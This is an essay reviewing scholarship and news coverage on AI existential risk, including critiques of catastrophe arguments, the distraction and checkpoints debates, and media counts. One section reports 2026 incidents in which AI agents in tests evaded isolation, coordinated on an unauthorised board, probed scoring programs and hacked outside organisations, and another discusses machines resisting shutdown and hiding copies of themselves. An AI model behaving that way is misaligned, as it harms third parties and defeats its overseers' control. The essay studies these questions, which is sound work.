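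Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, how the papers treat time, probability and plausibility, and which material, economic, institutional and social conditions they discuss. They assessed plausibility because nobody can verify or refute such forecasts now. They also looked for dramatic metaphors and for subjects that the papers left out.

The choice of databases matters because much of the AI safety community publishes on forums, as Ahmed and her colleagues found, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a book. The search terms also omitted "superintelligence" and "alignment", so the search could miss a technical paper on controlling advanced systems if it didn't use words like "extinction". Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view, and suspect that critics of the existential-risk case publish elsewhere.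 Their review therefore covers peer-reviewed work that matched certain search terms, which may not be the best work on either side.

### Minds, dates and power supplies

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, citing the Turing test or games such as chess and Go in which a machine beat a human champion. Bareis and colleagues object that winning a game does not show general ability. They also found that a considerable share of the papers bring consciousness, sentience or free will into their discussion of loss of control. One paper divides history at the moment when machines become self-conscious, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it grasps its own mortality. The writers tend to assume that enough computing power will produce a mind, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed this for decades.

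The objection is a fair criticism of those papers, but the main argument for AI catastrophe does not need a conscious machine. Swoboda and colleagues set out its usual steps. People find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. Whatever the machine's goal, acquiring resources and resisting being switched off would help it reach that goal, as Bostrom argued. If it has also improved itself far beyond human ability by the time people notice the mistake, it can outwit them. It could do all this without feeling anything, just as a chess program can take a queen without feeling anything. One of the 81 papers, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, defines the dangerous systems by their skill at things like planning, persuasion and hacking.

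The second set of findings concerns how papers use numbers to persuade. Several papers cite a survey in which AI researchers on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. A larger survey in 2023 moved that date to 2047, which suggests that such figures are unreliable. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues use the historian Theodore Porter's phrase "technologies of distance" to explain that calculations like these persuade people because they look impartial and make whoever produces them look like an expert. Reassuring papers use numbers in the same way. According to Bareis and colleagues, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that programs built on models such as ChatGPT could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%.

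Other writers expect AGI to arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky suggests that clear evidence of its approach may appear only in the last two years before it arrives. Bareis and colleagues point out that this creates a sense that time to act is running out. Someone who expects little warning also need not reconsider the forecast when no warning comes.

Their third and most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, money or political conditions that advanced AI would need. This gap affects the argument's most ambitious step, Good's intelligence explosion, because somebody would still have to manufacture and power each improved machine. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the collection, argues that growth in AI would run into physical limits and that each advance takes more research effort than the last.

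Adding economics and politics could also make catastrophe look more likely. Companies in a race have a reason to shorten their safety tests, and governments that fear a rival may let them. Bareis and colleagues treat real-world conditions mainly as constraints that the papers ignore, and give less thought to conditions that might increase the danger.

They also report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no" rather than counts, so a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 60 of the papers invoke consciousness. They have published the list of papers, so someone else could do the counting.

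Bareis and colleagues turned these findings into a heuristic, a list of questions for officials and scholars who have to judge a forecast of AI catastrophe. Does the author infer general ability from games and benchmarks? Does the text shift from discussing AI to discussing AGI, and if so, what would count as proof that AGI had arrived? Does the author assume that growth will be exponential, or treat catastrophe as an event one can calculate? Who owns the infrastructure? Does the author, or the author's employer, gain from drawing attention to AI? These are good questions, but they were designed to expose exaggerated alarm. Officials who also want to catch misplaced reassurance would have to add others, such as whether an author assumes that companies will notice a dangerous model in time.

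### Speculative ethics and wishful worries

Bareis and colleagues take the term "speculative ethics" from the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who in 2007 criticised how ethicists discussed nanotechnology. He examined if-then arguments, such as the claim that if engineers could link brains to computers, then we would have to decide who may have the implants. Such an argument turns a mere possibility into a task for today, and people become so absorbed in the task that they forget nobody has shown the implants will work. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

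People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe often claim that if someone built a superintelligent machine with goals unlike ours, it might destroy us. Readers can accept this claim without accepting that anyone will build such a machine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* similarly criticises theorists who believe superintelligence would end human life whatever the world was like when it arrived.

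Defenders can reply that it is often sensible to act on a mere possibility. Families insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. However, insurers have records of thousands of fires, and no such records exist for superintelligent machines. Their absence doesn't make precaution foolish, but it does make it hard to say how much precaution is justified.

The phrase "wishful worries", which Belsunces Gonçalves also borrowed, comes from a 2019 essay by the historian of technology David Brock. He defined them as "problems that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the agonies of the present. Someone who worries about how people will fill their time once robots do all the work assumes that robots will do that work well. Someone who fears a machine too clever to control likewise assumes that the machine will be very clever, and this assumption flatters the company that makes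 it.

The label fits a company head better than it fits Hinton, who left Google before he began his warnings. It also describes how a worry helps promote a product, and such a worry can still be justified. For example, a missile manufacturer that says its missile could destroy a city is promoting the missile, but the claim may still be true.

### Engineers and philosophers on AGI

Bareis and colleagues link the faults in these papers to the dominance of computer scientists and some analytical philosophers in the literature. An earlier discourse analysis of academic writing on AGI ethics, based on a search in May 2019, allows a comparison between technical and philosophical work. It also covered 81 works, with 38 from an engineering database, 39 from a philosophy database and four from both. The researcher coded every passage about ethics and grouped the codes into themes.

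Both groups saw preventing existential risk as the central task of AGI ethics and stressed duties to future generations, but they disagreed about who should govern AGI. Writers in the engineering database wanted to give technical experts more authority, and feared that politicians would respond to public anxiety with short-sighted rules. Writers in the philosophy database preferred wider public participation, and some doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine that did not exist. Because both groups gave priority to existential risk, more philosophers would probably not have made the literature less concerned with catastrophe. The subjects that Bareis and colleagues found missing, such as ownership and investment, are more familiar to economists, sociologists and political scientists.

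The comparison sorts works by database rather than by their writers' training, which weakens it. For example, its account of the technical side quotes Galanos, the STS scholar who criticised Hawking's and Musk's authority on AI, while its account of the philosophical side relies heavily on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how librarians catalogue articles.

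### Truth, sincerity and rightness

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, assessed the argument that AGI is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could wipe out humanity if nobody controls it. They used a standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communication that aims at mutual understanding from strategic action, in which people try to get their way through bargaining, authority or hidden agendas. Someone who seeks understanding implicitly claims that a statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms of the situation, and listeners can challenge any of these claims. Westerstrand and colleagues concluded that the argument fails on all three counts.

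Westerstrand and colleagues dispute the truth of the case for AI catastrophe by arguing that the idea of an intelligent machine rests on a confusion about minds. When some neuroscientists write that the brain sees, knows or reasons, they commit what Westerstrand and colleagues call the mereological fallacy, crediting a part with what only the whole person can do. The paper adds that physics cannot explain everything made of matter, and invites readers to try explaining the 2008 financial crisis in terms of atoms. In its authors' view, intelligence likewise depends on a body and a life shared with other people.

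This may be a good reason to doubt that a computer could understand anything as a person does, but it does not rule out the abilities that the extinction argument needs, such as planning, deceiving and breaking into other computers. Westerstrand and colleagues accept that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons, but insist that AI by itself could no more pose such a risk than any other material object could.

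Sincerity is harder to test, since it depends on motives. Westerstrand and colleagues point out that Altman warned of extinction while leading a company that was trying to build AGI, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while he publicly called for regulation. They admit that they cannot know what speakers are thinking and that some probably believe what they say. Yet their conclusion refers to the "untruthfulness of the proponents" in general. Evidence about Altman can't show whether Bengio or the earnest young researchers Ahmed interviewed are sincere.

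On rightness, they object that the argument depends on Western liberal ideas and on longtermism, while poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya bear some of the burdens of AI. But they define rightness as fitting the norms of a given setting, and they grant that the argument could be legitimate for someone who accepts liberal individualism and a form of utilitarianism. Their deeper objection is to those norms, which they recognise goes beyond Habermas's test. The argument also does not need longtermism, because some researchers and company heads expect AGI within years, and killing everyone now alive would be terrible even if future generations did not matter.

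### The distraction thesis, premise by premise

Defenders of the existential-risk case have in turn examined their critics' arguments. Swoboda and colleagues assessed these arguments in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The team took arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rewrote them as numbered premises, without claiming that any particular critic held every premise.

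The distraction thesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from present harms. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, the first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing that they should regulate themselves, companies steer public debate towards future risks, and politicians write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

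Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. They accept that executives are prominent, but point out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence on policy, and usually played down the dangers of their products. They find little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive told employees that the biased pictures its Gemini model had produced were unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. Against the claim about politicians, they cite American measures on deepfakes and discrimination.

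They reject the second premise because attention is not always fixed, and concern about one danger can increase interest in others. They rely on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations and internet searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown.

Their strongest point is that critics often describe what companies gain from talk of extinction and assume that the talk produced the gain. But Grunewald's figures have a similar problem. Interest in present harms could have grown after ChatGPT, but less than it would have without the extinction debate. Testing this would require a comparison, such as an experiment in which only some people read about extinction.

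Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there could be "some distraction" in practice. For example, a regulator who makes developers clean biased training data may be putting effort into work that would do little to prevent loss of control. They set out to refute the conclusion that the debate distracts, which doesn't specify by how much, so this concession gives critics part of what they want and leaves the size of the effect in dispute.

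### Would people stop it in time?

Other critics make what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. They accept that superintelligence might be possible and dangerous, but argue that humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before such a machine could threaten it: building the machine, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the machine access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to switch it off. They conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each checkpoint. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version of the argument when he advised people who feared a doomsday computer not to build one.

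Swoboda and colleagues accept that people will face such choices, but doubt that the later ones would help. A superintelligence surpasses people in almost everything, including persuasion and hacking, so they expect it to earn its own money, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. This argument is too easy, because it defines the machine as having every ability and then concludes that nothing could stop it. Bareis and colleagues' question about infrastructure is useful here, because a hidden copy of a very large model would still need specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and somebody might notice how much it was using.

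Swoboda and colleagues' reply is better for the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build. Stopping there would require people to recognise a dangerous system beforehand and then cooperate. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and experts would probably disagree about how dangerous it was. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that no leading laboratory heeded the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

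### What the incidents of 2026 add

Bareis and colleagues finished their review in 2025. In summer 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked organisations outside the companies testing them. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

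Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

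These events show that developers can lose control of agents during a test, that agents can coordinate when their developers believe they are isolated, and that outsiders can suffer the damage. Loss of control in this limited sense is no longer speculative. METR's explanation also fits an early step in the argument for catastrophe. An agent trying to score well has a reason to find out how the scoring works, and may break into a computer to do so. It can do this without being conscious or hating anyone. Bareis and colleagues' warning about human-like language still applies, because "trying" is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did.

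The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking tests of hacking ability, so they did not start hacking unprompted. To endanger humanity, AI systems would have to keep running outside their developers' control, defeat attempts to shut them down, and gain the means to kill people everywhere. Breaking into a company's systems might be a step towards that, but nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from it.

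Anthropic's disclosure also gives some support to the third argument Swoboda and colleagues assess, the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI becomes dangerous through familiar human failings such as carelessness, so governments should correct these instead of studying superintelligence. People had configured Anthropic's tests badly, and better procedures might have prevented the breaches. But Swoboda and colleagues reply that one may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which mistakes matter most. An engineer who had never considered that isolated agents might find a way to communicate would be less likely to check for it.

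In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to destroy them and turn it off. In the Hugging Face attack, people did notice, but slowly. OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company later paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause shows that a company can stop for a while after an accident, but it doesn't answer the harder question of whether competing companies would stop together before one.

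### The objection from symmetry

Bareis and colleagues explain alarm about AI partly by what people gain from it. In their account, companies raise their value, scholars collect citations, and dramatic language attracts journalists. But Bareis and colleagues treat monopolies and the policing of vulnerable groups as plain facts, and do not ask who gains from drawing attention to them. Westerstrand and colleagues do much the same. This seems to breach the symmetry rule, which requires analysts to use the same kinds of explanation for beliefs they share and beliefs they reject.

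The objection is older than the dispute over AGI, and STS scholars themselves developed it. Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch named the fault in *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985). They observed that sociologists of social problems treated some claims as products of society while quietly relying on others as facts. For example, a sociologist might use politics to explain why officials changed their minds about whether marijuana was addictive, while assuming that the drug itself had not changed. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), Bruno Latour argued that critics had a similar habit of exposing the hidden interests behind beliefs they disliked while being firm realists about the things they cared for.

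One answer is that the evidence for present harms differs from the evidence for extinction. A man whom the police arrested because face recognition software misidentified him can describe what happened, and a court can examine the record, while nobody can examine an extinction that has not occurred. This is a good reason to be more confident about present harms, but beliefs about them still need sociological explanation, because the symmetry rule applies to true beliefs too. A historian could ask which foundations, journalists and academic careers helped to make algorithmic bias a public issue without implying that the bias is any less real.

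In *Captives of Controversy* (1990), Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin drew on their own studies of scientific disputes to argue that a symmetrical analysis usually helps the side with less scientific authority, because it treats that side's claims as seriously as the establishment's. On this view, an analyst cannot stay neutral and might as well be open about taking sides. Collins defended neutrality as a method, whatever use the parties make of the results. It is unclear whom a symmetrical study would help in the AGI dispute. Company heads have more money and better access to ministers than their critics, but eminent scientists disagree about the danger.

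Bareis and colleagues have a simpler defence. They set out to judge how plausible certain futures are, so they have to reach a verdict, whereas Bloor's sociologist does not. They still need to apply the same standard to everyone, and they sometimes fail to. They put Andreessen in a group of longtermists who encourage alarmist claims, although his manifesto lists existential risk among the ideas he opposes. Their suspicion that journals reward sensational claims could apply equally to papers that predict social collapse from disinformation or permanent rule by technology companies. They did not collect a comparison group of such papers, so their review cannot show that writers on extinction speculate more freely than others who write about the future of AI.

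## Studies of news coverage

Bareis and colleagues suspect that dramatic claims about AI attract journalists. Before ChatGPT, however, Canadian journalists seem to have made too little of the controversy over AI. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) asked why people embraced such a disruptive technology so uncritically. They studied Canada's long-established news organisations and concluded that these had helped to make AI a "cold controversy".

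### How routine reporting kept AI cold

In a 1998 essay, Michel Callon, one of the scholars who studied the French waste dispute, called a situation hot when people disagree about nearly everything, including who is affected and whose facts count. In a cold situation, they agree on these points and leave the rest to specialists. ANDRA's burial plan was cold until residents heard about it. A controversy over AI is cold when people have reasons to disagree and are willing to do so, but their disagreement rarely unsettles the accepted account of what AI is for.

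Newspapers can keep a controversy cold without censoring anyone. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study of AI in the news, reports that Dandurand and colleagues consider the promotion of Canadian AI as a national cause central to this process. Hinton worked in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, and in 2017 the federal government committed 125 million Canadian dollars to a national AI strategy. A reporter covering such an announcement can quote a minister, a laboratory director and a start-up founder before the deadline. All three want the industry to grow, and they also explain what AI is. A critic of police surveillance is not at the event, and an editor may regard her objection as a different story. Even if every article is accurate, readers may rarely encounter anyone who doubts the plan.

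In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that Clearview AI had broken the law by collecting billions of photographs of people from the internet so that police could search them by face. Canadian newspapers covered the finding, so "freezing out" cannot mean that they ignored scandals. The claim is more convincing if reporters treated such cases as one company's misconduct and kept covering AI in general as an economic opportunity.

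In *An industry-led debate*, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 British newspaper articles from 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage. The analysis found that concern about losing control of AI had already been growing, alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

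In *How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) compared English-language news from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and journalists linked it more closely with danger. But the coverage also centred more on experts and political leaders. A controversy can therefore become more alarming while the same kinds of people go on defining it. For example, an article could quote Altman on both the promise and the dangers of AI without quoting a critic of his company.

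### Counting stories about extinction and other harms

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a June 2023 cover of *Time* that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and claims that doomsday scenarios were flooding the media at the time. Three large studies allow a rough check of this claim. Two are by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025): *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, which covered 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covered six. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared the lessons about AI in news stories from four regions. All three studies used English-language articles published between January 2022 and autumn 2024, and relied on language models to sort them.

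| | Articles | Existential risk | Present harms (nearest categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that report a harm | 7.2% | Economic risks 25.3%, privacy 13.6%, discrimination 13.0% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that report a harm | No separate category | Socioeconomic and environmental harms 25.2% to 44.7%, discrimination and toxic content 15.5% to 25.9%, depending on the country |
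| Piper and Pearman, four regions | 8,924 about AI, 4,000 others for comparison | Not counted | Not counted |

For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues began with links to more than 1.2 million articles that contained any of 41 terms, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They kept only those from national news outlets with a known political leaning and were able to download 42,853. Many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each harm in one sentence and assigned it to a category. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand to develop the categories and check the model.

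Articles on existential risk make up 7.2% of the articles that report some harm, but less than 3% of everything the team downloaded. The 7.2% is probably too high, because GPT-4o applied the label too often. The researchers had marked 38 of their 1,060 summaries as existential, and GPT-4o found 36 of those but also marked about a dozen others. The published instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly give "existential threats" the definition of another category, about unequal access to AI. If the team used that version, GPT-4o must have relied on the category's name.

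These figures count against the idea that extinction dominated the news for the whole period, since articles about jobs, deception, privacy or bias were far more common. They do not refute Freethink, because each is an average over 34 months, the first eleven of them before ChatGPT's release, and could hide a burst of doomsday stories in the early summer of 2023.

It is harder to say how much of this coverage was about present harms, because Allaham and colleagues sorted harms by kind, not by when they occur. They put 50.6% of the articles under "societal risks". Stories about jobs already lost to software and jobs that might vanish in 20 years both count as economic, as does the fear that AI will one day make finance too complicated for anyone to control. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues have proposed categories closer to the public dispute. *Method, Mind, and Morality* lists their four narratives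 about AI as existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks and a balanced view.

The count is also weakest on one of the harms that STS scholars discuss most, the concentration of power in a few companies. The researchers had assigned 22 of their hand-sorted summaries to this category, and GPT-4o identified about six of them. The team left the category out of its main results, so those results don't show that newspapers ignored corporate power.

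The six-country study cannot provide a second estimate for existential risk because none of its categories isolates that risk. Allaham and colleagues sorted harms using a list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier classifications. The nearest category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in between 14.4% of articles (Australia) and 21.4% (Israel). It covers machines that pursue their own goals, but also software that works badly. A story about terrorists using AI to cause mass death would fall under misuse instead. The two studies also use the same news database and cover almost the same months, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

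Both offer some support for the idea that AI stayed cold after ChatGPT. Only 38% of articles in the larger collection and 40% in the smaller one reported any harm. Some of the other articles probably mentioned AI only in passing, which lowers these shares. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites research by Dennis Nguyen in which 47% of articles mainly about AI explicitly addressed risks, still less than half.

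### Why North American stories sound more cautious

Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, for the moral of each story and for keywords that summed it up. Words such as "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation" were more typical of North American stories, while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical of stories from China, India and the Middle East. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere.

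Piper and Pearman suspected that North American journalists write negatively about most topics, so they compared the AI articles with articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, the models rated about 33% of the AI articles as negative, but 41% of the others. Both shares were lower in every other region. When the researchers adjusted for negative sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. They concluded that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

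Their published prompts cast some doubt on this, because the prompts are about how the story represents AI, not how negative the story is. If they used these prompts, the adjustment removed some of the concern about AI that they wanted to isolate, and the real difference could be larger than 5 points. It is also unclear what a negative portrayal of AI means in an article that barely mentions it.

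Ownership could also explain part of the regional difference. The two Chinese sources were *China Daily*, which the Communist Party controls, and the *South China Morning Post*, which belonged to Alibaba, a company that develops AI models. Their reporters may have had less freedom to be sceptical about a national priority or an owner's product. If so, North American caution would need less explanation, because the optimism of some outlets elsewhere would be what was unusual.

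The keywords that count as cautionary include "fairness", "privacy" and "safety". A story about a biased hiring program and one about human extinction could therefore receive the same code, so the study provides no data for the last two columns of the table. The study also cannot show whether the Canadian press has changed since Dandurand and colleagues studied it, because the researchers grouped Toronto's *Globe and Mail* with three American newspapers.

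### Why a count reveals neither beliefs nor causes

These studies count every article once, however many people read it, so *Time*'s cover story has the same weight as a short item on a business website. A reader may also finish an article about extinction convinced that the idea is silly, and only surveys and experiments can measure how often that happens.

Part of the problem arises when GPT-4o reduces an article to a list of harms. If a newspaper reports that LeCun ridiculed the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, the summary might read "AI could wipe out humanity", and the article would count as coverage of existential risk. Counting harms this way shows which ones came up, but not whether the journalist or the people quoted took them seriously.

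Allaham and colleagues infer national attitudes from their counts. They write that Britain "deems" malicious use the most important risk, and suggest that South African outlets' attention to economic harms may reflect the value placed on social justice in African countries. But the *Guardian* supplied 38% of the British articles, and one website, *Daily Maverick*, supplied 148 of the 206 South African ones, so the counts may reflect the interests of those two newsrooms more than national values. The team does say that interpreting national differences properly would require local scholars.

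Counting stories also does not show why journalists wrote them. If stories about extinction doubled in June 2023, the cause could have been the statement of 30 May, Hinton's departure from Google, or editors noticing that frightening stories about ChatGPT attracted readers. Allaham and colleagues found broadly the same priorities in all six regions they studied, and mention industry influence and shared ideas of what is newsworthy as possible reasons, but they did not test either. Newspapers in many countries also reprint the same reports from Reuters and the Associated Press, which would produce similar coverage even if their editors disagreed about what mattered. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to interview editors or trace the wording of articles back to press releases and agency reports.

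### When AI danger becomes partisan

The six-country study shows what a classification can miss. Among American outlets, the most right-wing group had the highest share of articles reporting misuse of AI by malicious actors, at 43.1%, followed by the most left-wing group at 36.2%. These figures alone do not show that right and left shared a fear of criminals and terrorists.

Allaham and colleagues then read some of the summaries and found that left- and right-wing outlets had reported different risks. Right-wing outlets had reported that the government might misuse AI to "make AI woke" or to remove conservative thought from the internet. Left-wing outlets had reported that AI might spread far-right propaganda and, in a few cases, that it might advise terrorists on biological weapons. The MIT category covers both propaganda and weapons of mass destruction, so GPT-4o had classified these stories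 correctly, and a more accurate model would have produced the same misleading total. In the team's tests on 300 summaries, GPT-4o's choices closely matched human ones.

Close reading quickly shows that complaints about woke chatbots and warnings about biological weapons differ in who is blamed and what remedies are proposed. But it cannot establish how common each kind of story is, and readers with strong opinions may remember the examples that support their views. Close reading works best when it follows a count, as it did here, because the count identifies which articles need reading.

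The right-wing group is also small, with about 460 articles, nearly all from five websites. One of these, NewsBusters, exists to expose liberal bias in the media and supplied 116 articles, so it is unsurprising that the group included complaints about AI favouring left-wing news sources. The result is better evidence about a few opinion sites than about conservative journalism in general.

Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, analysed how Fox News, a much larger conservative outlet, has discussed AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. She found that Fox presents the danger mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as ideological overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals must guard against themselves. She calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism.

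Hansen argues that such coverage limits which policies seem legitimate. If China is the danger, the obvious answer is to build AI faster than China does. If the Left is the danger, the answer is to remove the restrictions it has supposedly put into chatbots. If careless users are the danger, they should learn to spot scams. None of these answers requires a company to slow down or let outsiders inspect its models. An analysis of broadcasts and articles cannot show whether Fox's viewers and Republican politicians draw these conclusions.

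"Anti-communism" is a less convincing label for all of this, because the Biden administration also treated Chinese AI as a security threat and restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. An analysis of one outlet cannot show which themes are unique to that outlet. Hansen openly aims to promote an alternative way of discussing AI risk, based on human flourishing.

Her findings also need reconciling with the counts, in which right-wing outlets were somewhat more likely to report existential risk. In the 27-country study, 9.1% of their articles did so, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. In the American articles on AI safety, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. The findings are compatible, since conservative outlets can evidently worry about existential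 risk as well as China and woke chatbots. Some of the regional contrasts, however, are too unreliable to interpret. In Australia and New Zealand, 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, but 3 articles out of 13 would give that percentage, and the team says that such outlets were barely present there.

*American Paranoia* (2024), an essay on an anthropology blog, disputes the partisan interpretation. In 1964, the historian Richard Hofstadter described a "paranoid style" in American politics, which he associated with the right. The essay finds the same style in AI coverage from both Fox News and *The New York Times*, and applies Hofstadter's phrase for the paranoid's enemy, "amoral superman", to AI. This is compatible with Hansen's findings, since two outlets can tell the same kind of story with different villains. However, calling the coverage "paranoid" prejudges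 whether the fear is excessive, and an analyst who follows the symmetry rule would look for a more neutral word.

The split may be stronger in the United States than elsewhere. In the British articles from 2018, right-leaning outlets emphasised investment and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. Five years later, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about AI and ChatGPT.

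### The dispute as displaced political conflict

*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* goes further than these studies of partisan coverage and argues that much of the public argument is only nominally about AI. The preprint analyses 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube videos from the French broadcaster TF1 between March 2022 and May 2024. It compares videos on AI with videos on electric vehicles, nuclear technologies and climate change, and examines how much their commenters overlap with political parties' followers.

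Its argument comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who studied how populist movements form. People begin with separate grievances, such as low wages, closed hospitals or a later retirement age. These have little in common until someone blames them all on the same opponent, such as "the elites". Blaming this opponent then unites people who would never have agreed on a programme. On this theory, a political conflict can form around a shared enemy without a shared object of dispute.

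The preprint reports that AI attracted only a weak public of its own, where a public is a recognisable group of people who return to a subject and argue about it. Most of the hostility was vertical, meaning that it was aimed at elites and institutions. For example, a commenter who is furious about the French pension reform of 2023 might write under a video on chatbots that "they" will use AI to control everyone. That comment adds little to an argument about chatbots and makes more sense as another accusation against people in power. The preprint accordingly describes AI as a symbol of institutional power.

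This challenges the super-controversy account because that account treats AI as the subject of the dispute, even if AI's own backers started it. It also challenges the idea that democracy improves when more people acquire the knowledge to criticise a technology, as French residents did with nuclear waste. The preprint objects that, by this standard, lay people are recognised only once they can argue like experts. Someone who only distrusts the government and the companies also has a political position, and may have good reasons for it.

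The argument is broader than its evidence, which consists of YouTube comments rather than news coverage. People who comment under a broadcaster's videos are unlikely to be typical of its audience, let alone of France, and many may comment because they are angry. The million comments should not be read as a million opinions, because it is not known how many came from frequent commenters. AI's public could also be weak because it has had little time to form. French people have argued about nuclear power for half a century, whereas ChatGPT was 18 months old when the comment collection ended.

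The comparison with other subjects is the best part of the design because it keeps the channel and the website the same. If commenters attacked elites just as often under videos about nuclear power and climate change, the antagonism would be a general feature of TF1's comment section, not specific to AI. More frequent attacks under videos about AI would greatly strengthen the claim that AI has become a symbol of power. To show that the anger is displaced, a researcher would also have to follow the same people across subjects and find that they expressed the same grievances.

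Even a successful test would leave much of the super-controversy account intact, because Marres and colleagues used the term to describe how AI's backers behave, while the preprint describes how an audience responds. For example, a viewer can take a company head's warning that AI is dangerous as further proof that such executives cannot be trusted.

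## Consultations that ask experts which AI disputes matter

Counting news stories or comments can only reveal disputes that are already public. If companies strongly influence what newspapers print about AI, a count of news stories will largely reflect the companies' priorities. Marres and her British colleagues therefore developed controversy elicitation, in which they ask a wide group of experts which disputes matter, including any that the press and officials have overlooked. Gobbo and colleagues give another reason for asking, which is that people may be able to name a problem such as bias but not say what AI contributes to it, and often need help to work this out.

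The method also has a political purpose, as the researchers were trying to change the debate as well as study it. In a summary of the project, the University of Warwick and its partners promised to "extend and redistribute the range of expertise" relevant to making AI serve the public.

### Whom the team asked and what they answered

The team took its definition of an expert from the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who argued that scientists should not be the only judges of evidence when facts are uncertain and decisions urgent. It covers anyone who has experience of an issue and is committed to debating it seriously. This is much wider than Collins's contributory expertise, because it includes a campaigner who has spent years investigating police cameras, even if she could not train a neural network.

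In an online consultation in autumn 2021, the team asked UK-based experts in AI and society to identify the most important, and possibly overlooked, controversies about AI in the previous ten years. Respondents also suggested publications about these controversies. The team later recruited about 35 workshop participants from among the respondents, so at least that many people must have answered.

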